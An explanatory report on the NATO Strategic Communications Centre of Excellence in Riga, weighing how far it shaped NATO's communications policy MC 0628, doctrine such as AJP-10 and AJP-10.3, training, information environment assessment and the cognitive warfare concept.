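# The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and its influence on alliance doctrine

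## What is the NATO StratCom centre, and what can it decide?

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence is a research and training organisation in Riga, Latvia. Its staff study how hostile states and groups try to sway people in NATO countries, and train the officers and officials who handle communication for the alliance and its governments. The centre opened in 2014, and by its own count sixteen countries now belong to it. It is outside NATO's chain of command and cannot set NATO policy, so it can influence the alliance only if others use its work.

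NATO's military defines strategic communications (StratCom) as joining communication work to all other military activity in order to understand and shape the information environment. That environment consists of information itself, the people and systems that receive and pass it on, and the mental, virtual and physical space in which this happens. The definition comes from MC 0628, a policy that the nations agreed in 2017. The text is public in *NATO Military Policy on Strategic Communications* (2017), the letter with which Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), which commands NATO's operations, passed the policy to its subordinates.

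Three related terms recur in NATO's documents. Information environment assessment (IEA) is NATO's continuous process for understanding audiences and hostile messaging and judging the effect of its own communication. "Information threats" refers to deliberate, harmful and coordinated manipulation of information by hostile actors. Cognitive warfare has competing definitions, but it broadly means activities meant to affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting how people think.

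### Founding, members and money

The centre, which publishes as NATO StratCom COE, began work in January 2014. By its own account, seven countries signed its founding memorandums on 1 July and NATO accredited it on 1 September. NATO's leaders welcomed the centre at their Wales summit that month.

Russia seized Crimea in between, in February and March. Mark Laity, SHAPE's chief of strategic communications during the seizure, argues in *The Birth and Coming of Age of NATO Stratcom* (2021) that accreditation would have come eventually, but that the attack sped it up and won the centre more support. The dates fit his account, since the centre was already at work before the seizure, but nobody can say how long accreditation would otherwise have taken.

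Jānis Sārts directs the centre and was still its director in December 2026. That month, Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026) reported his view that Russia now aims its information operations less at Latvia than at larger allies.

The seven founders were Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Finland joined in 2016, Sweden in 2017, Canada in 2018, Slovakia in 2019, Denmark and the United States in 2020, Hungary in 2021 and Spain later. Finland and Sweden joined the centre years before they joined NATO. NATO StratCom COE's *About us* lists these sixteen members, half of the alliance, and adds that France, Australia, Greece and Norway are in the process of joining.

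Other lists differ slightly. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops concepts and coordinates the centres of excellence, publishes a yearly directory of them. Its *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) already lists Australia as a participant and Belgium as in the process of joining. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, announced the accession on a visit to Riga, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium joins NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga*.

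American participation may be shrinking. In January The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a Pentagon plan that would affect about 200 military personnel and mostly reduce American involvement in NATO's centres of excellence. According to Defence24, the Pentagon would do this mainly by leaving posts empty when tours of duty end. It is unclear whether any of those posts are in Riga. The centre still listed the United States as a member in August 2026.

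The participating countries supply the staff and the money. In September 2024 the team included experts from 17 nations, according to Allied Command Transformation's *Decoding the Information Environment* (2024). Current figures for headcount and budget are harder to find. The centre publishes audited accounts on its website, but in December 2025 the newest entry in NATO StratCom COE's *Annual Reports* was for 2021.

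### What a centre of excellence is

NATO has accredited 30 centres of excellence, each devoted to one subject, from naval mine warfare to military medicine. The idea, which dates from 2003, is that one or more countries set up and pay for a body of specialists and offer its expertise to the alliance. Allied Command Transformation's summary of the rules begins with "no cost to NATO". The sponsoring nations pay for buildings and operations, and NATO's common budget can contribute only in exceptional cases. A centre must also follow NATO's procedures and doctrine, and must not duplicate anything the alliance already has.

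Accreditation takes several steps. A country makes a formal offer to the chairman of the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, in which every member nation has a representative. If the committee accepts, it tasks ACT with developing the centre. The committee later endorses the result, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body, gives final approval. ACT then reassesses each centre from time to time, and carried out eleven such assessments in 2025. To pass, a centre has to show expertise in four fields:

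- developing and testing concepts;
- doctrine and standards;
- education, training, exercises and evaluation;
- analysis and lessons learned, which means studying operations and exercises so that forces can improve on them.

NATO cannot order the centres to do work, according to ACT. A headquarters that wants a study or a course files a request for support, normally before June for work in the following year. The centre checks whether it has the people and the knowledge, and ACT sets priorities if requests compete. The centre's steering committee then accepts or rejects the request. Accredited centres should give NATO's requests priority, but only within the resources that their committees allow.

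The steering committee of the centre in Riga has one voting representative from each participating country. NATO StratCom COE describes it as the main body for guidance, oversight and decisions. The committee approves the programme of work and the operating budget and supervises how the centre carries them out. Latvia, as the host and lead nation, appoints the chair, currently the director of the military public affairs department in its defence ministry. Centre staff may not represent a country on the committee. The centre's director therefore manages a programme approved by national officials who answer to their own governments.

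Within these limits, the centre can decide a good deal about its own output. In 2025 it published more than 15 studies and held 18 events, including the Riga StratCom Dialogue, a conference with over 800 participants. The 2026 titles listed on its home page include a study of Russia's propaganda system and another on disrupting hostile actors. The centre states that it does not speak for NATO, so such studies are not the alliance's position, though a reader could easily mistake them for it because NATO's name is on the cover.

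### How an idea becomes a NATO rule

NATO's rules on communication come in four ranks of document, and a different authority approves each.

Political policy ranks highest, and the North Atlantic Council adopts it with the agreement of every member nation. The policy for StratCom is the NATO Strategic Communications Policy of 29 September 2009. Officials at NATO's political headquarters in Brussels, mainly in its Public Diplomacy Division, drafted it in close contact with SHAPE. Laity recalls that on the day the draft went to the Secretary General and the nations, two staff members, one from each headquarters, added a phrase that gave StratCom the purpose of advancing NATO's aims. The earlier wording had only called for communicators to coordinate. Neither staff member could approve policy. Laity thinks StratCom would have developed very differently without the addition, because the nations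 find it even harder to change an agreed policy than to agree on one.

Military Committee policy comes next. Laity calls it "an order from the nations to NATO's military", and MC 0628 shows how such a policy is made. In April 2015 the Military Committee tasked the two strategic commands, ACT and Allied Command Operations (which SHAPE heads), with preparing a text. A very small team wrote the first draft, and national representatives then worked through later versions. The committee agreed the policy on 28 June 2017 and the Council endorsed it on 19 July. On 14 August SHAPE instructed its subordinate headquarters to carry it out. The policy binds NATO's own commands, headquarters and operations, but national forces may organise their communication as they see fit.

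Doctrine ranks below policy and is the guidance that staffs use to plan and run operations. NATO issues it in manuals called Allied Joint Publications (AJPs), and AJP-10 covers StratCom. Each manual has a custodian, a nation or organisation that is responsible for the text and leads its drafting and revision. The member nations then ratify the manual. The Military Committee is also responsible for promulgating and monitoring doctrine on StratCom.

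A centre of excellence can draft allied documents at this level. Allied Command Transformation counts 42 allied documents that have one of the centres as custodian. The Riga centre is custodian of the doctrine on military public affairs, the branch that deals with journalists and the public, and the member states ratified that text in late 2024. A custodian drafts the document, but the nations decide the final text. Drafts and national comments are seldom published, so outsiders can see little of what happens between those two stages.

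Command directives rank lowest and are the quickest to produce. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who leads SHAPE, can issue one on the commander's own authority. SHAPE's staff write it, and no nation has to sign. It applies only in NATO's military headquarters and in NATO-led operations.

Ideas sometimes move up through these ranks instead of down. SHAPE released its first StratCom directive on 15 September 2008, a year before the Council had any policy on the subject. Laity, whose office drafted the directive, writes that an official who helped create the Council's policy told him it would not have existed without the directive. He has an obvious interest in that account, but he also writes that many elements of the directive reappeared in the policy. Tracing where a document's content came from therefore requires looking at how it was drafted, because its rank shows only who authorised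 it.

### The observer's seat

Annex B of MC 0628, in the copy that SHAPE circulated, sets the terms of a StratCom working group under the Military Committee and makes the centre an observer. The group reviews all of NATO's StratCom policies, directives and doctrine and recommends changes. It meets quarterly or as required, and senior national specialists join it at least once a year.

Only the national representatives vote. ACT and Allied Command Operations are full members of the group and may speak and have their views recorded, but they cannot enter a reservation. The annex does not specify whether an observer may also speak and have its views recorded. The centre's representative can at least hear proposals early and talk to the delegates who will decide on them. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the centre has done this, since the chair sends the summary records to members and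 participants. The distribution list of the 2017 letter gives some idea of the centre's standing, because SHAPE sent the policy to its subordinate headquarters for action and to the centre for information.

There is also a less formal route, because the NATO countries on the centre's steering committee vote in the working group too. A government that pays for the centre's research could present a proposal from that research to the Military Committee as its national position. The finished document would then not show where the proposal began.

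### What would count as influence

The centre cannot adopt NATO documents, so any claim that it shaped one has to rest on evidence of its influence in the work of others. Three kinds of evidence are available, and they differ in what they can prove.

The centre's influence is easiest to verify when a NATO document gives it a formal task, such as serving as custodian of a manual. In a smaller example, MC 0628's annex on assessing the information environment names the centre among the existing organisations that NATO should use for this work. Such documents show that NATO wanted the centre involved, but not what the centre delivered or whether the nations kept any of it.

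A match in wording or method is stronger evidence of influence. If a definition or technique appears in the centre's work and later in a NATO document, NATO may well have taken it from the centre, provided the two had no common source. A common source is hard to rule out because NATO has few communicators, and people who attend the same meetings and read the same drafts will arrive at the same phrases without borrowing from each other.

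Testimony can reveal what the documents leave out, such as who persuaded whom, but it comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Laity describes his article, which appeared in the centre's own journal, as a personal history written with "a degree of passion and even anger". Praise from Allied Command Transformation (ACT) needs the same caution, because ACT coordinates the centres and promotes their work. In its 2024 profile, ACT wrote that the Riga centre had established itself as "one of the primary research and fusion hubs" in its field. The centre's entry in the 2026 catalogue has the same phrase, so the two statements are better counted as one.

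## How far did the centre shape NATO's communications policy, doctrine and training?

The centre most clearly influenced training and one doctrine manual, AJP-10.3, which covers military public affairs. It had little visible role in the policy MC 0628, because SHAPE had worked out most of the policy's ideas before the centre opened. The centre's role in AJP-10, the main StratCom manual, is uncertain.

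### The dispute over MC 0628

Before 2017, three groups of military communicators worked under separate NATO policies. Public affairs officers dealt with journalists and the public. Psychological operations staff produced messages to influence chosen audiences, and information operations staff planned and coordinated activities meant to have an effect in the information environment. Laity recalls that public affairs officers reported directly to the commander, while the other two groups were mostly tiny sections deep inside the operations branch. SHAPE's small StratCom section could advise all three groups but could not direct them.

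MC 0628 put the three groups under one director of communications in each NATO headquarters. In the letter that circulated the policy, SHAPE described StratCom as moving from an advisory and coordinating role to "holding the Commander's delegated authority". The policy also set eight principles, including that words and actions must match and that objectives should come from NATO's policy, strategy and narrative (its account of what it is doing and why).

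Public affairs officers were the main opponents, and Laity, who was on the other side, gives their reasons. Existing policy gave the chief public affairs officer direct access to the commander, a rare privilege for fairly junior officers, who feared losing it inside a larger directorate. Many also thought journalists would trust them less if they worked closely with psychological operations staff, whom the media regard as propagandists. The most conservative held that their job was to inform, never to influence. In November 2012 George Little, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for public affairs, tried to replace the term StratCom with "communication synchronization", a task mostly for public affairs staff.

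Laity rejects the line between informing and influencing. He thinks all information influences people, so the useful question is how to do it ethically. But the objectors had a point, and the final policy largely accepts it, acknowledging that NATO would lose credibility if people thought it was using public affairs to influence audiences or the media inappropriately. The policy therefore bars public affairs staff from any role in planning or carrying out psychological operations, information operations or deception. Their chief also keeps direct access to the commander.

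The policy took almost two years to negotiate. The Military Committee's tasking of April 2015 included a clause accepting that the work might lead to changes in other communication policies. Laity considers that clause fundamental, because opponents had used those policies to block a unified approach. The first draft reached NATO's International Military Staff on 4 August 2015, and four more major drafts followed.

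Most of the argument concerned a few paragraphs on structure. At a meeting of national representatives, one leading nation objected to grouping the three functions at all. Its representative accepted a compromise in June 2016, but colleagues at home criticised the deal and the nation withdrew its agreement. Laity does not name the country, though he writes that the main obstacle was largely the American public affairs community. Someone also leaked a draft to Reuters.

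Germany then raised its own objections. General Werner Freers, SHAPE's German chief of staff, told the German national staff to find a compromise with SHAPE's StratCom team. The two groups added text that further protected public affairs and addressed German concerns about psychological operations. Germany withdrew its block, and the other objector, by then isolated, gave way.

The centre hardly appears in this account. Laity calls it "a strong ally" but adds that it "was still in its early stages during the 0628 debate". The dates support him, since the centre inaugurated its headquarters in August 2015, the same month the first draft arrived, and Laity writes that the final text differed little from that draft. The definition of StratCom did not change after December 2015. Many of the ideas were also much older than the centre. Laity traces them to a whiteboard in Kabul in 2006, where the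 communicators of a British-led NATO headquarters tried to work out why the Taliban were winning the argument.

Laity's modest estimate of the centre's part in the policy is fairly believable. It suits him to credit SHAPE, but he was writing in the centre's own journal, where he could easily have been more generous about its role.

The policy itself offers only weak support for Laity's account. Its ten references are all official NATO papers and none comes from the centre, but the drafters of such a policy would be unlikely to cite outside research anyway. The centre was producing relevant work at the time, including a study of the Afghan campaign with a detailed history of StratCom's development at NATO (NATO StratCom COE, 2016), although some source documents were classified and unavailable. Neither Laity's account nor the policy's references show that the negotiators used the study.

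NATO's rules would have allowed the centre to do more. Other centres of excellence have worked on documents of the same rank as MC 0628. In NATO's 2025 catalogue of the centres (NATO, 2024), the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Kalkar, Germany, lists Military Committee policies among the texts for which it is custodian. That centre, however, dates from 2005 and had far longer to establish itself.

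### AJP-10 and the question of who drafted it

MC 0628 set out how headquarters should organise their communicators. Staff first got guidance on how to do the work from a handbook that NATO issued in September 2017 (NATO, 2017). The plan for the handbook also predated the centre, since a military concept of August 2010 had tasked ACT with writing it. NATO's first full doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Strategic Communications* (2023), or AJP-10, followed on 13 March 2023.

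AJP-10 turns the policy's grouping into a numbered staff branch. NATO headquarters already had branches such as J2 for intelligence and J3 for operations, and the manual adds J10 for StratCom. The J10 director reports directly to the headquarters' leadership, and no other branch may come in between. The J10 staff have three main functions:

- studying audiences and assessing how NATO's activities affect them;
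- planning information activities and fitting them into the headquarters' other plans;
- communicating, through media work, photography, digital channels and face-to-face meetings.

The manual also changes where planning should start, requiring commanders to treat effects on how people think as "the primary consideration for the planning and conduct of all activities". Under this approach, even a successful battle is useful only if it helps to influence the people whose behaviour matters to NATO's objectives. Staff must check that actions, images and words all carry the same narrative. For example, a show of military strength may deter an adversary but can also look provocative, so NATO has to explain its purpose.

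Not every headquarters has adopted the new structure. According to a British note in the UK's September 2023 edition, the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a British-led NATO headquarters, had not created a J10 branch and instead placed StratCom in its Joint Fires and Influence branch.

It is harder to find out who wrote AJP-10. The letter that put it into force names the body in which the nations approved it, the Military Committee Joint Standardization Board, but no custodian. Chapter 2 gives the commander of ACT authority over developing StratCom doctrine, in consultation with Allied Command Operations and the NATO Standardization Office.

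The third section of that chapter does list the centre in Riga among four organisations that support ACT's commander in StratCom, alongside the Joint Warfare Centre, the Joint Force Training Centre and the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre. The Riga centre's entry covers education and training and does not mention doctrine. Its observer seat let it follow the working group that coordinates StratCom doctrine, and its experts may have written passages or commented on drafts, but AJP-10 does not show that they did.

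### Rival definitions of StratCom

In 2019 the centre's terminology group defined StratCom much more broadly than NATO did, as "everything an actor does to achieve objectives in a contested environment", guided by the actor's values and interests. This could apply to a government, a company or an armed group. MC 0628's definition covers only how NATO's military combines communication with its other activities. AJP-10 kept that definition almost word for word, mainly changing NATO's "aims and objectives" to its "strategic aims and objectives".

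Doctrine has to follow policy, and AJP-10's preface identifies MC 0628 as its principal enabling document. Even if its drafters preferred the centre's definition, AJP-10 could not have adopted it without departing from a text that the nations had argued over for two years. The definition's absence from AJP-10 therefore does not show that NATO considered and rejected it. AJP-10 follows the policy even in small choices of wording. Its opening paragraph describes StratCom as a way to "appropriately" inform and influence audiences, and a footnote traces that adverb to the policy's passage about public affairs.

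The drafters had more freedom in explaining the definition, so the explanation is a better place to look for the centre's influence. The manual comes closer to the centre's view there, describing StratCom as using "all means of communication", including actions, and as guiding every NATO activity. However, MC 0628 already contained the idea that all actions send messages and that every part of the force therefore carries out StratCom. SHAPE's 2008 directive had also required operations to be consistent with NATO's narrative. The drafters could have taken the broader view from either document without reading the centre's work.

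National governments can also use other definitions. The British edition of AJP-10 adds its own definition of defence strategic communication as the use of defence to influence audiences and so advance national interests. British users follow this definition where the terms differ. The centre's definition could likewise have influenced national governments or universities without changing NATO's text.

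### The doctrines of 2024

NATO Allied Command Transformation made a stronger claim for the centre's influence on doctrine in *Shaping the Future of Strategic Communications in NATO* (2025), crediting it with "publishing NATO's first strategic communications fundamentals doctrine" in 2024. The article does not give the document's title or number.

The centre's own entry in NATO's 2025 catalogue has an earlier version of the claim. According to the entry, the centre had "promulgated the first edition" of a new doctrine containing the fundamentals of StratCom for the operational level, at which commanders plan and run campaigns. The text was then in its first round of evaluation. ACT's later article adds no detail about the document, so it may just repeat the centre's account.

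The document could be AJP-10, which was a first edition, sets out the fundamentals and is mainly for the strategic and operational levels. The date doesn't fit, because AJP-10 came out in March 2023. But the catalogue mentions the doctrine in a general account of the centre's recent work and gives no publication date, so ACT may have assumed that it appeared in 2024. The document could also be a separate, more detailed publication below AJP-10. Neither statement settles the matter, but AJP-10 seems slightly more likely, since it would be odd for NATO to issue another "first" StratCom doctrine a year later.

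Whichever document it was, the centre could not have put it into force alone, because the NATO Standardization Office promulgates allied doctrine. "Promulgated" may therefore loosely mean that the centre led the drafting or saw the text through to approval. Some other centres describe such work more exactly. In NATO's *2026 COE Catalogue* (2026), for example, the space centre in Toulouse gives the number of its manual, AJP-3.29, and the month it became custodian, and reports that it released two study drafts in 2025.

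The centre's best-documented contribution to NATO doctrine is the public affairs manual, *AJP-10.3 Military Public Affairs*, dated September 2024. The 2025 catalogue identifies the centre as custodian of the doctrine that became this manual. It seems to have filled a gap, since AJP-10's list of related joint publications, when AJP-10 appeared, included manuals on psychological operations and information operations but none on public affairs.

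The centre, a StratCom organisation, was now leading the work on doctrine for public affairs, the branch that had most resisted StratCom. This is also a sign of how far the earlier dispute had faded. The centre still had to work within the Military Committee's separate policy on public affairs and within AJP-10, which already fixed the place of public affairs officers in a headquarters. Only a comparison of the drafts could show which parts of the final manual came from the centre.

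The centre's connection with NATO's 2024 approach to countering information threats is less clear. The approach overlaps with AJP-10, which makes J10 staff responsible for countering hostile information and disinformation. The centre shares this interest, since ACT says it was established to understand and counter information threats, but none of the documents discussed so far shows that it helped to write the approach.

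### Who runs the training

NATO has given the centre a formal role in training, and that role has grown. In 2017, MC 0628 made Allied Command Operations responsible for training requirements and ACT responsible for meeting them. It named the NATO School in Oberammergau, Germany, as a place for courses, but its section on training did not mention the centre. In 2021, Laity reported that SHAPE's StratCom staff set the standards and numbers for training, and that the centre had more recently become responsible for ensuring the training took place.

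AJP-10 confirms this arrangement. SHAPE's director of communications is the "requirements authority", who defines what people in StratCom posts must be able to do. A separate NATO publication, ASCP-01, sets out the minimum standards. As "Department Head", the centre manages the training requirements for individuals and whole headquarters. NATO compares those requirements with the training on offer, holds an annual conference on the subject and records the results in a yearly plan. ACT works through the centre and the schools to ensure that instructors and course content meet SHAPE's standards.

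This role gives the centre a say in which courses NATO offers and how good they are. It has less control over what communicators must learn, which SHAPE decides. The role is standard for centres of excellence, and those for space, human intelligence and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have it in their own subjects.

National governments do much of the training themselves. They must make sure the people they send to NATO's StratCom posts already meet the agreed standards. Britain, for instance, runs its own courses in information operations, psychological operations, audience analysis and defence communication. The centre can influence these courses through the common system but does not control them.

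The centre also offers an online course on its website, "Introduction to StratCom", and runs a course on AI for communicators. It is unclear how many people it trains. All 30 centres of excellence together support more than 150 NATO-approved courses and train nearly 20,000 people a year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *DCOS* (2025), but that total covers every military subject and is little help in estimating the Riga centre's share. The centre for chemical, biological and nuclear defence is more specific, reporting over 200 students from 25 countries on ten courses in 2024.

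Attendance alone would not show whether the training works. In 2021 Laity complained that NATO had too few communicators, that they were not trained well enough, and that senior StratCom posts usually went to officers from other fields with little or no training in communication. The centre can hardly be blamed for this, since it had only recently taken on its role, but his complaint provides a baseline. A fair test of the centre's work would be whether those posts now go to better-trained people.

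## Did information environment assessment and cognitive warfare reach NATO through the centre?

Neither idea seems to have reached NATO through the centre, although the centre has done work related to both. NATO's commands developed information environment assessment (IEA) themselves, to meet a need that predated the centre by years. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) led the work on cognitive warfare, and the centre may have contributed.

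### A need that NATO found in Afghanistan

In 2006, as NATO moved into the restive south of Afghanistan, its communicators in Kabul realised that they "really lacked knowledge" of the people they were trying to persuade, according to Laity, then NATO's spokesman there. The regional teams that might have supplied it had poor links to Kabul and followed their own nations' priorities. Most people in the main towns already opposed the Taliban, but opinion in the countryside was mixed, and there the Taliban were shaping how people understood events.

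Laity calls this a gap in IEA. He was writing in 2021 and may have applied a later name to it, so his account is better evidence for the age of the problem than for the age of the method. The problem persisted into late 2015 and early 2016, when a contractor reviewing NATO's communications listed IEA among the known deficiencies, along with training and social media. The centre was then about two years old, and NATO had little need of it to identify the gap.

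### What Annex D asked for

The nations turned the need into a requirement in 2017, in Annex D of MC 0628. In the copy that SHAPE circulated, the annex describes a permanent mechanism for assessing the information environment, focused on places where a crisis might develop. It would run 24 hours a day and be directly linked to SHAPE. Its staff would combine open sources and analysis of digital media with classified information, watch for hostile propaganda and early signs of trouble, and help develop NATO's own narrative. The annex lists ten fields of expertise the work requires, from military intelligence to marketing. Nations could contribute information and would have access to the results.

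Under the annex, NATO is to use existing organisations as far as possible, "including the StratCom COE", to avoid duplicating work. The centre is the only organisation named in this clause, which suggests that the nations expected it to contribute. But the clause does not assign it a particular task.

The design also made the daily work difficult for the centre. SHAPE needed assessments at any hour, based partly on classified material, whereas the centre is outside the chain of command and normally plans its work a year ahead. It was better placed to supply studies, methods and training.

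### How the commands built it

NATO's International Military Staff tasked the two strategic commands, ACT and Allied Command Operations, with developing IEA. ACT's experimentation branch then ran a series of trials, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2020 Fact Sheet* (2020) lists. The branch reported on a first field experiment in February 2018, on assessing adversaries' communication in March, and on assessing NATO's own communication in August.

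The largest trial took place that autumn during Trident Juncture, a NATO exercise in Norway. Paxton (2018), in *Trident Juncture and the Information Environment*, describes how it worked. Joint Force Command Naples, one of NATO's operational headquarters, set up an information fusion cell in Oslo from 25 October to 7 November. Analysts in several places monitored what people were saying about the exercise and sorted it into three kinds:

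- "own" communication, from NATO itself;
- "hostile" communication, from adversaries;
- "earned" communication, from everyone else.

A second group of analysts compared the findings with NATO's communication objectives and wrote a report for the cell's director and higher commanders. Paxton, then ACT's chief of public affairs, writes that the cell's staff came from NATO's headquarters, the joint force commands in Naples and Brunssum, ACT, contributing nations, private companies and the Norwegian hosts. He does not list the centre, though one of its staff could have come as part of a national contribution.

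ACT declared an initial capability in June 2019 and planned to complete it in 2022. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023) describes the first version as based on "internal methodologies and a minimal core workforce". That wording fits the other signs that the commands devised the method, although "internal" could loosely include a NATO-accredited centre.

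The commands missed the 2022 target. In April 2023 the North Atlantic Council had still not approved the programme plan, and ACT was using a prototype called Merlin to test ways of analysing the data. Staffing was as much of a problem as software. ACT calculated that full capability would require 48 new civilian posts and 18 reclassified military ones, because very few nations had military staff who could analyse large amounts of public data.

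NATO has since turned to commercial suppliers. In February 2026 Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI announced that the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) had chosen them to supply AI-enabled monitoring tools, according to ADS Advance's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026). A month later the agency announced plans to buy a platform on which IEA staff could also label data, share reports and receive warnings. NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Platform* (2026) puts the cost at about €5 million, with a contract planned for 30 November 2026 and up to a year of work to follow. Even if the project stays on schedule, NATO might not have the whole platform until late 2027, ten years after Annex D.

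### The process, step by step

The method for information environment assessment is public. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (AJP-10.1, 2023) gives the work to a dedicated team within a headquarters' information operations staff. The team's findings go to the commander together with the intelligence staff's separate study of the adversary and the terrain.

To illustrate what the team does, suppose that during a NATO exercise a false story spreads online that soldiers have spilled fuel into a reservoir and poisoned a nearby town's water.

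The work starts before the exercise, with a *baseline analysis* of the region's history, culture, geography and main audiences. Joint force commands are supposed to publish these analyses regularly. In the example, the baseline might mention that an army base polluted the town's river 20 years ago, which would help explain why people believe the story.

*Human factors analysis* adds detail, usually through a grid that sets political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information factors against areas, structures, capabilities, organisations, people and events. Staff filling it in would identify, for example, the water company, the mayor and the local radio station. They also study how information travels through the population and how women's and men's situations differ.

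In *communications analysis*, the team then sorts communications into the three categories from Trident Juncture and studies the narratives behind them. The website that invented the story is hostile communication. A newspaper report about worried residents is earned communication, even if it repeats the false claim. Staff would also check whether NATO's own announcements about the exercise had reached the town.

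*Audience analysis* sorts people into three categories by their relation to the outcome NATO wants. The public are aware of the situation, stakeholders can affect the outcome or be affected by it, and actors are already affecting it. Staff map the links between groups and chart each group by how friendly or hostile it is and how much it can affect the outcome. Parents in the town might appear as unsupportive stakeholders who listen to the water company's engineers. The team recommends which audiences to address and what effect to seek, and the commander decides.

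*Behaviour analysis* covers only audiences the commander has approved. AJP-10.1 uses a model from University College London in which any behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Parents may not know how to read a water test (capability), may have no access to the results (opportunity) and may distrust anything the army tells them (motivation). Each problem has a different remedy, and a NATO press release would solve none of them. Staff can also score possible effects on six criteria, such as how easy the target is to reach and how hard the effect would be to reverse. American special forces devised the scoring system in Vietnam for choosing targets.

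The last part, *assessment*, has four measures:

- activity: how many notices did NATO issue?
- performance: did staff issue them as planned?
- effectiveness: did residents go back to drinking tap water?
- success: in the commander's judgement, did the exercise achieve its aims?

The measures become harder to apply further down the list. AJP-10.1 acknowledges that effects take time and that staff cannot always reach the people concerned. It is also hard to tell what caused a change. If residents start drinking the water again, they may have trusted the town's own tests and never have seen NATO's notices.

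### What the centre supplied

Several parts of this process have fairly clear origins, none of them at the centre in Riga. The three categories of communication were in use at Trident Juncture, the behaviour model comes from a British university, and the scoring system is American. AJP-10.1's list of related documents includes several NATO handbooks and a StratCom handbook from the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, but no publication by the centre. The centre might still have helped with a separate IEA handbook, which NATO had not yet issued when AJP-10.1 appeared.

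The centre published *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, which Bergmanis-Korats, Bertolin and colleagues wrote specifically for IEA practitioners. The report considers which AI functions StratCom needs, which models need improvement, and what legal limits apply to studying audiences online. Practitioners may well have used it, but neither NCIA's notice nor NATO's public descriptions of IEA mention it.

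Two of the centre's other frameworks deal with closely related problems. The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Capability-report* describes the first, by James Pamment, a researcher at Lund University in Sweden, which is for defining and assessing a country's ability to counter disinformation and foreign interference. The second is for attribution, or working out who is behind an influence operation. The centre produced it with Hybrid CoE, a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats.

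Work on the attribution framework has continued outside NATO. An EU research project coordinated by the Psychological Defence Research Institute has published an updated version with new examples, according to the institute's *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*. But Pamment directs the institute and co-wrote the original framework, so the update is weak evidence that anyone else adopted the method.

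NATO's approach to information threats, which defence ministers endorsed on 18 October 2024, builds on IEA and adopts a common method called ABCDE, in which analysts examine the actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect of a threat (NATO, 2024). For the false story about the reservoir, they would ask who spread it, whether fake accounts helped, what it claimed, how far it travelled and what people did as a result. NATO also lists public attribution among its possible responses, so its approach overlaps with the centre's research. But the text does not credit the ABCDE method to anyone, and it mentions centres of excellence only as a group, among the outside experts with whom NATO wants to work more closely.

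Allied Command Transformation's profile of the centre, published a month earlier, is generous but does not mention IEA either. If the centre had supplied an important part of a programme that ACT was developing, ACT would probably have mentioned it.

### The cognitive warfare concept

NATO's innovation and science bodies were already discussing cognitive warfare when Allied Command Transformation (ACT) began to turn it into a formal concept, a document that defines a military problem and proposes how to deal with it. ACT held three research workshops in 2022. The first defined the problem, the second generated solutions and the third, in Madrid, developed them. In all, 167 people took part, according to ACT's *Workshop* (2022). They came from 20 NATO nations, ten centres of excellence, industry, the command structure and NATO's Science and Technology Organization.

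ACT did not name the ten centres. Riga was quite likely among them, because few other centres work on such closely related subjects, but proof that it attended would not show what its staff contributed. ACT's later *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) credits over 20 nations, numerous NATO commands, academics and industry experts with working on the concept, but does not mention the centres of excellence.

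The Madrid participants concluded that NATO "needs to seize the initiative in the Cognitive Dimension" and that it should gather local cultural and social knowledge widely but interpret it centrally. ACT planned an exploratory concept for early 2023 and a final one for summer 2024. It was still developing the concept in July 2024, and NATO had approved it by 2025. ACT also planned to include the subject in war games, experiments and NATO's defence planning.

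NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) defines cognitive warfare as activities, coordinated with other instruments of power, that affect attitudes and behaviour by "influencing, protecting, and/or disrupting individual and group cognitions" to gain an advantage. Cognition here includes emotion and unconscious processes as well as deliberate thought. One of ACT's examples is Russian disinformation that makes people less able to tell fact from fiction and, over time, less willing to trust the media.

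Cognitive warfare is broader than psychological operations because it also includes cyber operations and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. StratCom is a way for NATO to organise its own words and actions, while the new concept starts from what an opponent does to people's ability to think and decide, including the people who command NATO's forces. A hostile campaign that exhausted or confused a headquarters would count as cognitive warfare even if nobody there came to believe anything false.

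### The dispute over the term

Supporters of the concept think older doctrine is too reactive, because NATO tends to answer hostile messages after they have spread. That criticism was fair in 2014, when, by Laity's account, NATO was trying to catch up with Russia over Ukraine. It is less fair now, because IEA is meant to give early warning and NATO (2025) describes "pre-bunking", in which the alliance publishes accurate information before an expected falsehood spreads.

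Their other claim, that older doctrine misses attacks on thinking itself, is stronger. The assessment process in AJP-10.1 covers what audiences believe and do, but it has no step for checking whether an opponent has impaired the judgement of the commander who receives the results, even though the doctrine calls the cognitive dimension "decisive".

Critics reply that cognitive warfare is a new name for old practice. Laity made a similar argument about the word "hybrid" in the centre's journal in 2021, writing that it may mislead people into thinking they face something entirely new, when the conflicts it describes are better understood as a radical development of political warfare. The same could be said of much of ACT's material on cognitive warfare, especially its examples of propaganda and disinformation. The best answer is that the concept joins subjects NATO had kept separate. Under MC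 0628, for instance, cyberspace operations stay with their own branch, and StratCom staff only advise on their use.

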